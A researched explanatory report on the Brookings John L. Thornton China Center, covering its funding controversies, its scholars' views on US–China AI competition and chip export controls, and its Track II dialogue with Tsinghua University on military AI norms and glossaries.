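# The Brookings China Center on US–China AI competition and dialogue

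## The China Center, its leaders and its funding

The John L. Thornton China Center is part of the Foreign Policy program at the Brookings Institution, a private, nonprofit research institute in Washington. Brookings was founded in 1916 and had revenue of about $106 million in 2025. The center's scholars write on China's politics, economy and relations with the United States, and artificial intelligence has become one of their main subjects. Several also take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, a series of unofficial talks on AI and national security that Brookings has held since October 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

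### Founding and directors

Brookings announced the center in 2006 and credited it to a gift from John L. Thornton, then chairman of the Brookings board of trustees. Thornton had retired in 2003 as president and co-chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. At the time of the gift, he was a professor at Tsinghua and directed its Global Leadership Program. He had also paid for a China Initiative at Brookings, launched under the same director as the center.

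Reports differ on how much the center's founding donor gave. According to the Financial Times' *Brookings to launch China policy centre* (2006), he committed $2.5 million a year for five years, or $12.5 million in all. In 2021 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, used Brookings' annual reports to calculate that he had given $5 million for the center, out of total gifts of at least $16 million since 2004. The first figure is a pledge and the second is a tally of gifts, which may explain part of the gap.

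Brookings also used Thornton's money to open a Beijing office, the Brookings-Tsinghua Center, on the Tsinghua campus. The two institutions ran it as a partnership from October 2006 to October 2020, according to Brookings' *About the China Center*. In 2015 Brookings named Thornton co-chair of a new China Council, alongside Tsinghua's president, Qiu Yong. The Beijing office was separate from CISS, the partner in the AI talks, but Brookings had worked with Tsinghua for thirteen years before those talks began. Thornton, Brookings' chief donor on China, had a post at the university when that relationship started.

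The first director was Jeffrey Bader, who had spent 27 years in the State Department, on the National Security Council staff and in the office that negotiates US trade agreements. Kenneth Lieberthal, a University of Michigan political scientist and former Asia director on President Clinton's National Security Council, ran the center from 2009 to 2012, according to Brookings. Cheng Li, a specialist on China's political leaders, was director by 2015 and still held the post in 2021. The director in 2026 is Ryan Hass, who had White House experience before taking the job, as Bader and Lieberthal did.

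### The people and where they work

The Foreign Policy program, rather than the China Center alone, convenes the dialogue with Tsinghua. Some of the American participants belong to the program's Strobe Talbott Center, which works on security, strategy and technology, or to its AI and Emerging Technology Initiative. The program has long drawn on several units for its China work. For Brookings' *Rethinking US-China Competition* (2019), the program's director, Bruce Jones, brought together four scholars and affiliates, including Hass and Rush Doshi. The views that participants express in the talks are therefore not necessarily those of the China Center, and Brookings attributes the conclusions of its publications only to their authors.

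These are the people who recur:

- Ryan Hass directs the China Center and holds a Brookings chair in Taiwan studies. He worked on China in the Obama White House.
- Kyle Chan is a fellow in the center and its resident specialist on Chinese technology.
- Patricia M. Kim is a fellow in the center who works on Chinese foreign policy.
- R. David Edelman is a nonresident senior fellow in the center and directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under Obama he was a special assistant to the president and the administration's chief cyber diplomat.
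- Colin Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy from 2021 to 2023.
- Melanie Sisson is a senior fellow in the Strobe Talbott Center and studies defense strategy.
- Chris Meserole led the AI and Emerging Technology Initiative. In 2023 he became executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies.
- Rush Doshi, a former Brookings China fellow, joined President Biden's National Security Council in 2021 to work on China. He later moved to the Council on Foreign Relations.
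- Cheng Li, the former director, left for the University of Hong Kong in 2023.

Such moves are common at Brookings. The Washington Free Beacon counted at least 17 Brookings scholars who had joined the Biden administration by late 2021.

### Terms

Track I talks are between serving officials. Track II talks bring together experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Edelman, speaking with Hass in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), said the advantage of Track II is that participants can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. The weakness is that participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

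Three technical terms come up throughout the center's work on AI. Export controls are US rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of certain goods to certain buyers, in this case advanced AI chips to buyers in China. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Edelman compared a closed model to a meal in a restaurant and an open one to the recipe. He added that many models described as open fall short of that, since a developer can publish the weights but keep the training data private. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, and Edelman thinks there is a case that some form of it already exists.

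### The founding donor's other interests

The Washington Free Beacon reported in 2021 that Thornton, the donor the China Center is named after, had chaired the Silk Road Finance Corporation since 2016. The corporation develops projects for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. Scholars at the center had written about Belt and Road without mentioning his role. One of them, David Dollar, had called the common charge that the program traps poor countries in debt "exaggerated".

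Andrea Risotto, a Brookings spokeswoman, replied that the bylaws forbid trustees from influencing scholars' research or conclusions. The article documents a business interest that readers of those papers would have wanted to know about, but it gives no example of Thornton requesting or changing a conclusion. A scholar could easily reach Dollar's view without a donor's influence. The outlet also corrected its account of Thornton's role at the Confucius Institutes, China's state-backed language schools, after his lawyers objected. None of the work the article criticised was about AI.

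### Huawei

The Huawei case is better documented because the publication involved is public. In October 2017, *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation* (West and Bernstein, 2017) scored 17 cities on their use of technology in policing. Darrell West was the Brookings vice president in charge of Governance Studies, and Dan Bernstein was a fellow at another institute. A line at the front of the paper thanked Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, for its support.

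Partway through, the two authors presented two cities outside the 17 as successes for "integrated command centers", where police combine video, voice and data over a broadband radio network. The cities were Nairobi and Lijiang, a tourist city in southwest China. For Lijiang they repeated the police's own estimate that accidents had fallen by 50 percent and emergency response had become 30 percent more efficient. They attributed their descriptions of the two systems to "a research report" and unnamed "analysts", but the links on that page lead to a Huawei brochure of customer success stories. They did not say there that Huawei was the supplier, and they went on to recommend that other cities build such command centers. Huawei (2017) then publicised the study from its Innovation Day in Kuala Lumpur.

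Relying on Huawei's material also risked factual error. In *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, checked the company's claims about Kenya. Huawei had advertised a 46 percent fall in crime in 2015 in the areas its systems covered. Kenyan police figures for that year showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. West and Bernstein did not repeat the 46 percent figure, but they wrote that the Nairobi system had made policing more efficient.

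The journalist Isaac Stone Fish drew wider attention to the matter in The Washington Post in 2018. The Post reported that Huawei supported Brookings from 2012 to 2018. The Washington Free Beacon later put the price of the safe-city study at $300,000, while Funabashi (2019) referred less precisely to "six-figure donations". Brookings acknowledged the sponsorship on the study's opening pages, although some retellings suggest that it was hidden. The study did not disclose that Huawei had also sold the equipment in the success stories and supplied the evidence for them.

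Brookings had defenders, including Lo, who called the criticism guilt by association in a South China Morning Post column, *US hack leads the charge against China*. Lo wrote that the Chinese system merely monitored a popular river to prevent drownings and illegal dumping. That is milder than the study's account, in which the local police chief credited the system with reducing crime on and off the water. The complaint about sourcing applies regardless of what the cameras filmed.

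In Brookings' reply on record, Risotto told the Free Beacon in 2021 that donors may not influence research or recommendations. That general statement does not explain why a sponsor's brochure appeared as independent evidence. It is also unclear whether Brookings changed any rule because of Huawei. In its current answers to questions about foreign funding, Brookings says it stopped taking money from Qatar and Saudi Arabia but does not mention Huawei or Chinese companies in general.

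The case is limited evidence about the China Center, because the study came from the Center for Technology Innovation, in a different research program, and no China Center scholar wrote it. It does show that review at Brookings, which also houses the China Center, could let a sponsor's marketing through. In April 2021 Brookings held *Examining China's telecommunications ambitions*, an event on two new reports, one of them titled "Huawei meets history", which discussed American worries about the company's equipment. The event shows that Brookings was willing to examine Huawei by then, but Huawei's gifts had reportedly ended three years earlier, so it is poor evidence of how Brookings would have treated a current donor.

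### John Allen and Qatar

John R. Allen, a retired Marine general, became president of Brookings in late 2017 and later helped to start the dialogue with Tsinghua. Federal filings made public in June 2022 accused him of secretly lobbying for Qatar. Responsible Statecraft (2022), the magazine of the Quincy Institute, another think tank, reproduced an email in which Allen proposed to treat a weekend in Doha as a speaking engagement at his standard rate and to work out a longer arrangement while there. The visit took place in June 2017, before he became president of Brookings. The Nation's *The Government’s Investigation Into a Brookings Ex-President Should Worry Think Tanks* reported that he was also accused of obstructing the investigation.

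Brookings (2022) put Allen on leave on June 8 and said that it was not itself under investigation. Four days later, in *Letter of Resignation*, Allen (2022) asked the trustees to accept his departure. The inquiry ended early the next year without charges. Allen's lawyer said the Justice Department had told him it would bring none under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) or any other law. FARA requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register. The department gave no reasons, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ drops probe into former Brookings president's lobbying* (2023). There is therefore no public official account of which parts of the accusation were true.

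The affair involved neither Chinese money nor research on China, so it gives little reason to doubt the AI talks that Allen was involved in. It is more relevant to Brookings' reliance on Qatar, which The New York Times in 2014 called its largest foreign donor, with $14.8 million over four years. Brookings said in June 2022 that it had decided in early 2019 not to renew Qatari funding, but its current page dates the decision to early 2017. The earlier date would put the decision before Allen's trip, while the later one would mean that Brookings was still taking Qatar's money, or at least had not yet decided to stop, for more than a year of his presidency.

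### The current rules

Since 1983, Brookings has voluntarily published an annual report with its finances and a list of its donors, including foreign ones. It says that foreign governments together typically provide less than 5 percent of its support, and that it takes no money from the governments of China, Russia or Qatar. It ended its one research grant from Saudi Arabia in 2018, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Employees may not do anything that would require them or Brookings to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), and they must take training on the subject. Brookings accepts gifts only from donors who do not try to determine a scholar's recommendations in advance.

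The statement about the Chinese government would not have excluded Huawei, which is a company, and would not necessarily exclude the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body. The Washington Free Beacon describes the foundation as affiliated with the Communist Party and reports that it has given Brookings at least $500,000 since 2005. William Burns told Congress that he had cut ties with the foundation because of its influence work when he ran the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank.

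Rolland (2020), in *Commanding Ideas*, a study for the National Endowment for Democracy of how authoritarian governments use think tanks, recommended a stricter standard, under which think tanks would name every sponsor, publish the amount each gave, and sign no secret agreements. She also cautioned that the links between a sponsor, a project and its output are not always straightforward. A donor list alone would not be enough. Readers of the safe-city study, for example, knew who had paid for it but could not tell that the praise for the equipment came from its manufacturer.

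## How the center's scholars see China's AI and the rivalry

Scholars at the China Center broadly agree that American companies make the best AI models and that Chinese companies are not far behind. They disagree about how much the American lead matters and whether Washington can protect it by restricting chip sales. They also disagree about whether to call the competition a "race". When Hass raised the term on a Brookings podcast in June 2026, Chan said it oversimplified the relationship, and Edelman said American officials tended to use it to justify policies after the fact. About a year earlier, Kim had described a "high-stakes race" that deserved the attention it was getting.

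### Chan: several races at once

Kyle Chan told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to raise output in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services, and are not trying to reach AGI. His testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, expanded on the view he set out in March in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. His main evidence is two state programs, the 2017 AI development plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which both aim to bring AI into existing industries.

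China might prefer to compete on something other than computing power because American companies are spending far more on AI. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and AGI were all that counted. He thinks Chinese companies concentrate instead on making models efficient, getting people to adopt them, and building them into machines.

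On adoption, he pointed to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where downloads of Chinese models have overtaken downloads of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed Meta's Llama in popularity, and Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one copy may serve a million customers or none. They also include use by foreign companies, which does not raise productivity in Chinese factories, whereas Beijing's programs aim to spread AI through China's own economy.

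The argument about robots depends on supply chains. China makes large numbers of the batteries, sensors and motors used in electric cars and phones, and these parts also go into robots. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are testing humanoids on assembly lines. Chan expects a cycle in which working robots produce data that improve the next ones. He concedes that Waymo and Tesla lead in autonomous driving and that American companies make some of the best robotics models. His figures are good evidence that China can build robots, but weaker evidence that the robots do much useful work yet.

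Chan's claim about AGI is harder to establish. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about pursuing it, as he acknowledged, and a government plan for industry does not show what a lab would do with more chips. He names both scarcity and policy as reasons for China's course. If scarcity is the main reason, Chinese labs will start spending on scale as soon as they have the hardware. If policy is, they will use the extra chips to serve customers and run factories.

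### How Chinese labs save computing power

Much of the efficiency that Chan describes comes from two techniques, mixture-of-experts design and quantization. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an ordinary model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, while an ordinary model of the same size would need about 1.3 trillion.

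This reduces calculation but not memory, since the hardware must still hold all 671 billion parameters. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter less precisely. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. In a simple scheme, a group of parameters shares a scale factor, and the computer stores each parameter as a whole number from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.02, a parameter of 0.047 is stored as 2, which the computer converts back to 0.04. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a trillion-parameter model from about 2,000 gigabytes to about 500, so it needs fewer chips and spends less time moving data between memory and processor.

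The rounding errors can make a model worse, and Chan cited research that found such losses at very low precision. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is natively a 4-bit model, which makes it much cheaper to run. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also redesigned attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, because the computation it needs in the standard design grows with the square of the text's length. American labs work on quantization too, but Chan argues that Chinese labs give such work a more central place, largely out of necessity.

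### Kimi K3 and open-weight models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model up to then, and Fortune (2026) wrote that it appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. In April, Chan had put Chinese models "several months or more" behind. By the end of July, Chan (2026) wrote in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that the gap was much smaller than people had thought. He suggested that a Chinese model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, known for its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, might be "around the corner".

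He estimated that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. He named no test for that figure, so it is best read as an impression. Edelman had similarly said in June that companies told him privately they were uneasy about Chinese models but used them because they cost about 5 percent as much. Moonshot is giving away K3's weights, but Chan told Scientific American that it can still sell subscriptions and access to the model on its own servers after other companies begin to host it.

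American labs attribute the narrow gap to distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. They accuse Chinese competitors of doing this through networks of accounts that hide who is behind them. Chan accepts that this happens on a large scale and wants it stopped, but he doubts that it explains how close Chinese models are to the best. He cites the original methods in Chinese technical papers and the share of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which reached about half in 2022.

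Kimi K3 fits Chan's account of open models better than his account of China's aims. A China AI expert quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) called it an "ambitious, even risky" attempt to shed Chinese models' reputation as the cheap alternative. So at least one Chinese lab wants to compete at the frontier as well as on price, whatever the government's priorities are.

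### Hass and Kim: competing from American strengths

Before the current AI boom, Ryan Hass argued in *Stronger* (2021) that the United States would do better by renewing its own advantages than by trying to impede China. Sinica Podcast's *Ryan Hass on his new book, 'Stronger'* summed up the advice as running faster instead of tripping the other runner. Hass calls the relationship "competitive interdependence" because each country's fortunes depend partly on whether the two can coordinate on problems such as pandemics and nuclear proliferation. But he told Asia Experts Forum that there is no mutually satisfying compromise on Taiwan.

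He applied this reasoning to AI in an essay for Brookings' mid-2025 collection *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* He wrote that the idea of a race assumes Washington can control the pace of Chinese progress. He expected the two countries to run "side-by-side", since China has deep engineering talent and state money and will not settle for second place. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had already fallen from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Score differences do not convert neatly into months of lead, but his forecast of a persistently narrow gap has held up well so far.

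Hass also argues for managing risk. In *Principles for Managing U.S.-China Competition*, Hass (2018) had already urged the two governments to revive work on preventing incidents from escalating. In the AI essay, he worries that leaders who see only a race will treat every step by the other side as a threat. Kim takes the race more seriously than he does but reaches a compatible conclusion. She thinks Washington and Beijing both have too much at stake to let AI drive an uncontrolled escalation, and that terrorists and rogue states may not show the same restraint. AI is also much easier to obtain than enriched uranium. Chan has since described how an attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees all of it.

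Hass, Kim and Jeffrey Bader, the center's first director, wrote *A course correction in America's China policy* in 2022 as part of Brookings' Global China project. They put competition at the core of the relationship but warned that seeing it only as rivalry would leave Washington with fewer tools.

This approach works only if the United States looks after its strengths. Edelman thinks the United States is likely to lead at the frontier mainly because it attracts the world's best researchers. Yet Nicol Turner Lee, another contributor to the 2025 collection, reported that cuts at the National Science Foundation had reduced computer science funding by 31 percent and that the government had revoked, then restored, 1,800 student visas. In *An America adrift risks falling behind China*, Czin (2026), also at the China Center, agrees that American strength abroad depends on strength at home, but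 he is more pessimistic than Hass about whether American politics can produce it.

### Doshi and Meserole: a contest over political order

Rush Doshi, who directed the China Strategy Initiative at Brookings, sees China's technology policy as part of a larger effort to displace the United States. Doshi (2021) argued in *The long game* that Beijing has pursued this goal through three successive strategies. After 1989 it tried to blunt American power in Asia, after 2008 it began building its own order there, and after 2016 it began to do both worldwide. Each change followed events that altered how Chinese leaders judged American power, including the 2008 financial crisis and Donald Trump's election. Doshi thinks Beijing wants an order in which China takes the lead in AI and quantum computing from the United States.

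CFR's *A Review of Rush Doshi’s “The Long Game”* called the book excellent, while Paul (2021), in *What Biden’s Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, disputed it. Doshi's theory is about goals and Chan's is mostly about methods, so both can be right. A government that wanted to displace American influence could well try to do it with cheap, widely used models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) supports that reading. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and Beijing now also wants to set the rules for how people use AI.

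Chris Meserole's work concerns the effects of Chinese technology in the countries that buy it. In the Brookings paper *Exporting Digital Authoritarianism* (2019), he and Alina Polyakova argued that China had become a supplier of surveillance and censorship technology to governments that wanted more control over their citizens. Huawei's police command center in Nairobi, which another Brookings study had praised two years earlier, is an example of this technology.

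The argument applies less clearly to open-weight models. A police force with a Huawei network needs Huawei to maintain it, but a company that downloads Qwen can alter it and run it on its own machines without asking Alibaba. Elham Tabassi, another contributor to the 2025 collection, warned, however, that building such models into infrastructure could create lasting dependence and long-term strategic influence. The test is whether foreign users can switch to another model when a better one appears, and whether they keep the censorship that Chinese developers build in.

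Doshi differs from Hass most on what Washington should do. He recommends blunting China's efforts as well as rebuilding American strength, though without matching Beijing dollar for dollar, while Hass focuses almost entirely on rebuilding. Their disagreement bears directly on chip controls, which are a way of blunting China's efforts.

### Is a lead in the best models decisive?

At Chan's hearing, Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, made the opposing case, calling a decisive lead essential. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, argued that victory would probably go to "whoever fields the best models running on the best infrastructure", according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. The strongest reason to agree with them is that if the best models speed up AI research, the company that has them first will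 improve faster than its rivals and may never lose its lead.

Some advocates of an AI race have also argued for wide use of AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting most rapidly and effectively wins, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is close to Edelman's view that power lies in the diffusion of AI. Chan (2026) similarly predicted at the end of his written testimony that the winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains.

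Both men make an exception for a few military and security uses. A factory loses little by getting a model three months late, but in cybersecurity three months may be long enough to find holes in an opponent's systems before the opponent can repair them. For that reason, Chan wants the United States to keep its lead in cybersecurity.

Edelman said in June that the overall lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asked. He thinks AI could give cyber defenders a major advantage, since models can improve the code of organizations without skilled security staff. If he is right, a slightly better model would help an attacker less than Chan fears.

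The trend in the gap would be better evidence than its size today. If the lag grows with each generation of models, even as Chinese labs adopt every published technique, then being ahead does help a country extend its lead, and Moolenaar is right. If the lag stays at a few months, the question becomes an economic one, and the useful evidence would be output per worker in comparable Chinese and American firms before and after they adopt AI, which Chan's download counts and robot totals don't measure.

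### Do chip controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

DeepSeek's R1 model persuaded several Brookings scholars in 2025 that controls were reaching their limits. Melanie Sisson called it a "canary in the coal mine" because the company had succeeded under American restrictions, and she suggested investing in American strength instead. Hass wrote that the October 2022 controls had, if anything, backfired by setting off a national campaign for self-reliance in China. He granted that China had wanted self-reliance long before, and claimed only that the controls had made the campaign larger and faster. He also thought Washington had given up leverage it might have used to deter aggression against Taiwan.

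R1 was weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. DeepSeek built it on V3, which DeepSeek said it had trained on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington did not ban it until October 2023. R1 therefore showed how much a good team could do with slightly restricted chips, but not how the same team would do without them.

In a more careful 2026 account, Chan holds that both effects are real. In the near term, controls make it harder for Chinese labs to train large models. Over a longer period, they push China to build its own supply chain. Chinese companies held 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90 percent or more before 2023. But that change is partly a direct result of the ban, since domestic sellers gain share when their main competitor may not sell, so production figures are more informative. Huawei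 expects to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, plans 500,000.

Manufacturing is the bottleneck for China's AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and China cannot buy them. Chinese factories instead use older machines and expose each layer several times, so more chips come out faulty and each working chip costs more. Chan doubts that any single Huawei chip will match Nvidia's best. Huawei makes up part of the difference by linking hundreds of chips together, which uses more power.

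Kimi K3 seems to support Hass and Sisson's view. Semafor reported that analysts thought it underscored the limits of the controls, and Chan said many people outside China had not thought models that large could be trained on Chinese hardware. But he did not say which chips Moonshot had used, and in April he had listed smuggling and access to computing power abroad among the likely reasons Chinese labs keep up. If Moonshot relied on either, K3's narrow lag is stronger evidence of gaps in the controls than of their futility.

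Beijing's response to the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, supports the other side. Washington had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies before Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Soon after the meeting, the podcast *AI, Honestly* reported that China had told its companies not to buy, that nobody had signed a purchase agreement and that no chips had shipped. Beijing objected to depending on foreign chips and to an American demand that the chips pass through US territory first. Its refusal suggests that relaxing controls would not simply restore the old dependence, or the leverage that Hass regrets losing. The refusal does not prove that the controls caused the change, since China might have reached the same policy more slowly without them.

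A Chinese lab that had lost access to both smuggled chips and foreign data centers would be a better test of export controls than DeepSeek. If its next major model arrived late and further behind American models, that would show that controls slow China, at least while its chip factories lag. If Chinese labs stay within a few months of the best American models while training mainly on Huawei and Cambricon chips, Sisson's warning will have been right, and the restrictions will have helped create a competitor to Nvidia.

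## The dialogue with Tsinghua University

Washington can tighten or loosen limits on chip sales on its own, but it needs Beijing's help to keep a malfunctioning weapon from starting a war. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that around 2018 the two countries barely discussed military AI, although people in both capitals already spoke of an arms race. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025), he described how each country arms because the other is arming, which can lead to a conflict that neither wanted. Meserole favored starting with two countries because, in his reading, nuclear norms had also begun between two powers and then spread.

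### Fu Ying and John Allen

Tsinghua opened CISS in November 2018, less than a year before the talks began. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the center takes research commissions from Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. It has ties to the government but does not speak for it.

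The founding chair was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. She had also been ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. In July 2019 she moderated a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, as CISS (2019) reported. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that Brookings proposed a dialogue after that session.

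John Allen, then president of Brookings, had been writing about "hyperwar" with Amir Husain, the head of an AI company. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) described scenes from their first article in which swarms of autonomous weapons find and attack targets without waiting for a person. MeriTalk (2018) traced the word to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theaters at once, but Husain and Allen used it for a war in which people make very few decisions. Such speed is dangerous because a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who does not. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) wanted the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI to keep its competitive edge.

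Allen wrote *Turning Point* (West and Allen, 2020) with Darrell West, co-author of the Huawei-funded safe-city study. The book is mostly about civilian policy. It recommends ways for governments, businesses and individuals to promote trustworthy AI, and only one of its nine chapters covers defense.

Fu also believed that a lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield, according to the Stanley Center (2020). In remarks from November 2019, published in edited form as *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology*, she said that China would prefer an interdependent community with joint rules for safe AI. A year later, she told a Tsinghua forum that experts thought the weaponization of AI was inevitable, and she proposed an international committee to draft norms, according to the South China Morning Post.

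Allen and Fu both expected militaries to use AI. Allen worried most that machines would act too fast for their commanders to keep up, while Fu put more weight on the advantage that better machines would give one side. Both concerns are reasons to negotiate and also to build the weapons first.

### The essay of December 2020

*Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) is the first public account of the talks, which the participants had kept confidential for 15 months. Fu and Allen each signed a separate part, so Fu's proposals are not necessarily Allen's.

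Fu thought a total ban on autonomous weapons was unachievable and that states should apply existing international law to them. She also worried that a country could contaminate an opponent's training data so that the opponent's AI gave commanders false reconnaissance. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons by autonomy, and Fu gave five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. States could then specify what a person must do at each level. Fu offered no test for telling a "conditionally" automated weapon from a "highly" automated one, though a rule would depend on such tests. More than three years later, Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, still listed such a classification as future work. They reported that the two teams disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

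Allen described four topics the teams had discussed. They had asked whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI weapons, and how human oversight and proportionate force could prevent escalation. They had also discussed limits on training data, including a possible agreement not to corrupt data in ways that would make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones. Finally, they had considered the two countries' role in setting international norms.

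The teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the talks should continue. They did not name any forbidden targets, regions or types of data, so the most specific questions stayed open. Allen wanted governments to act soon because they would be less willing to give up a capability after paying for it and building it into their plans.

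### Meetings, money and participants

The first round took place in Beijing on October 23, 2019, and the second in Munich the following February, according to CISS (2021). The talks then moved online because of the pandemic. The teams have since met in person in third countries, including Indonesia, Italy and the United Arab Emirates. The ninth round was in Munich in February 2024, and the teams had completed 14 rounds by June 2026. Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. The organizers invited official observers and sent summaries to government departments. The meetings continued after Allen resigned from Brookings in 2022. Colin Kahl later became head of the American delegation.

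The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the project. Berggruen also publishes Noema, the magazine that ran the Fu–Allen essay. Minderoo was founded by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. Kahl said in 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo's support. Unlike Huawei in the safe-city case, neither funder sells the equipment under discussion.

Ryan Hass has led the project on the American side, and R. David Edelman, Melanie Sisson and Meserole have taken part. Others came from outside Brookings. CISS (2024) named three of them who attended the tenth round, in Bali: Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution; Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University; and Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic.

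CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) named 17 members of the Chinese team and mentioned a few others who preferred not to be identified. Of those named, Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting work at CISS. Lu Chuanying is a cybersecurity specialist who was then at a Shanghai research institute, and Qi Haotian teaches at Peking University. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead in 2021, came from the military's National University of Defense Technology. He is not on the 2024 list, though he could be one of the unnamed members.

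In the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If each country believes the other does not understand the dangers and will deploy unsafe weapons, each has a reason to cut corners on safety too. The memos showed each team that the other knew about the problems.

Schneider's war games had a similar purpose. She wrote scenarios in which an AI weapon caused an accident, and did not say which country owned it, so that nobody had to defend their own side. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and their choices revealed what each feared most. Schneider said the games had exposed misperceptions as well as common ground, but she did not give an example, so outsiders cannot judge how much anyone learned.

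### What the teams agreed

In April 2024, Hass and Kahl listed the results in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Both teams believed that the use of AI weapons should follow customary and international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality. Distinction means attacking only military targets, and proportionality means not causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The teams also agreed that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". They shared the view that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

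The points on law and oversight repeat what Allen reported in 2020. Accepting them required little of either government, because US policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and China had told the United Nations in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons must respect the laws of war. The word "appropriate" also allows almost any arrangement. The nuclear point was new and much more specific, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024.

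### Two glossaries

The teams had found that they used the same words differently. CISS proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings proposed 42; 25 terms were on both lists. In September 2023, CISS called these terms "overlapping entries" and still planned a joint glossary (CISS 2023). Later descriptions made the agreement sound broader. Xiao and Zhu wrote of "consensus on 25 terms", and China Daily reported a "shared glossary". But the two sides published separate documents. Hass and Kahl explained that the teams had chosen to compare their definitions rather than seek shared ones.

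The American and Chinese experts define "meaningful human control" differently. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts require operators to make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons", to know enough to ensure that the action is lawful, and to be properly trained. The weapon must also be built and tested for effective control. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese experts say the phrase is "not an official military term" and take it to mean that people confirm the weapon's actions "at critical mission points", such as when verifying the target and just before the strike.

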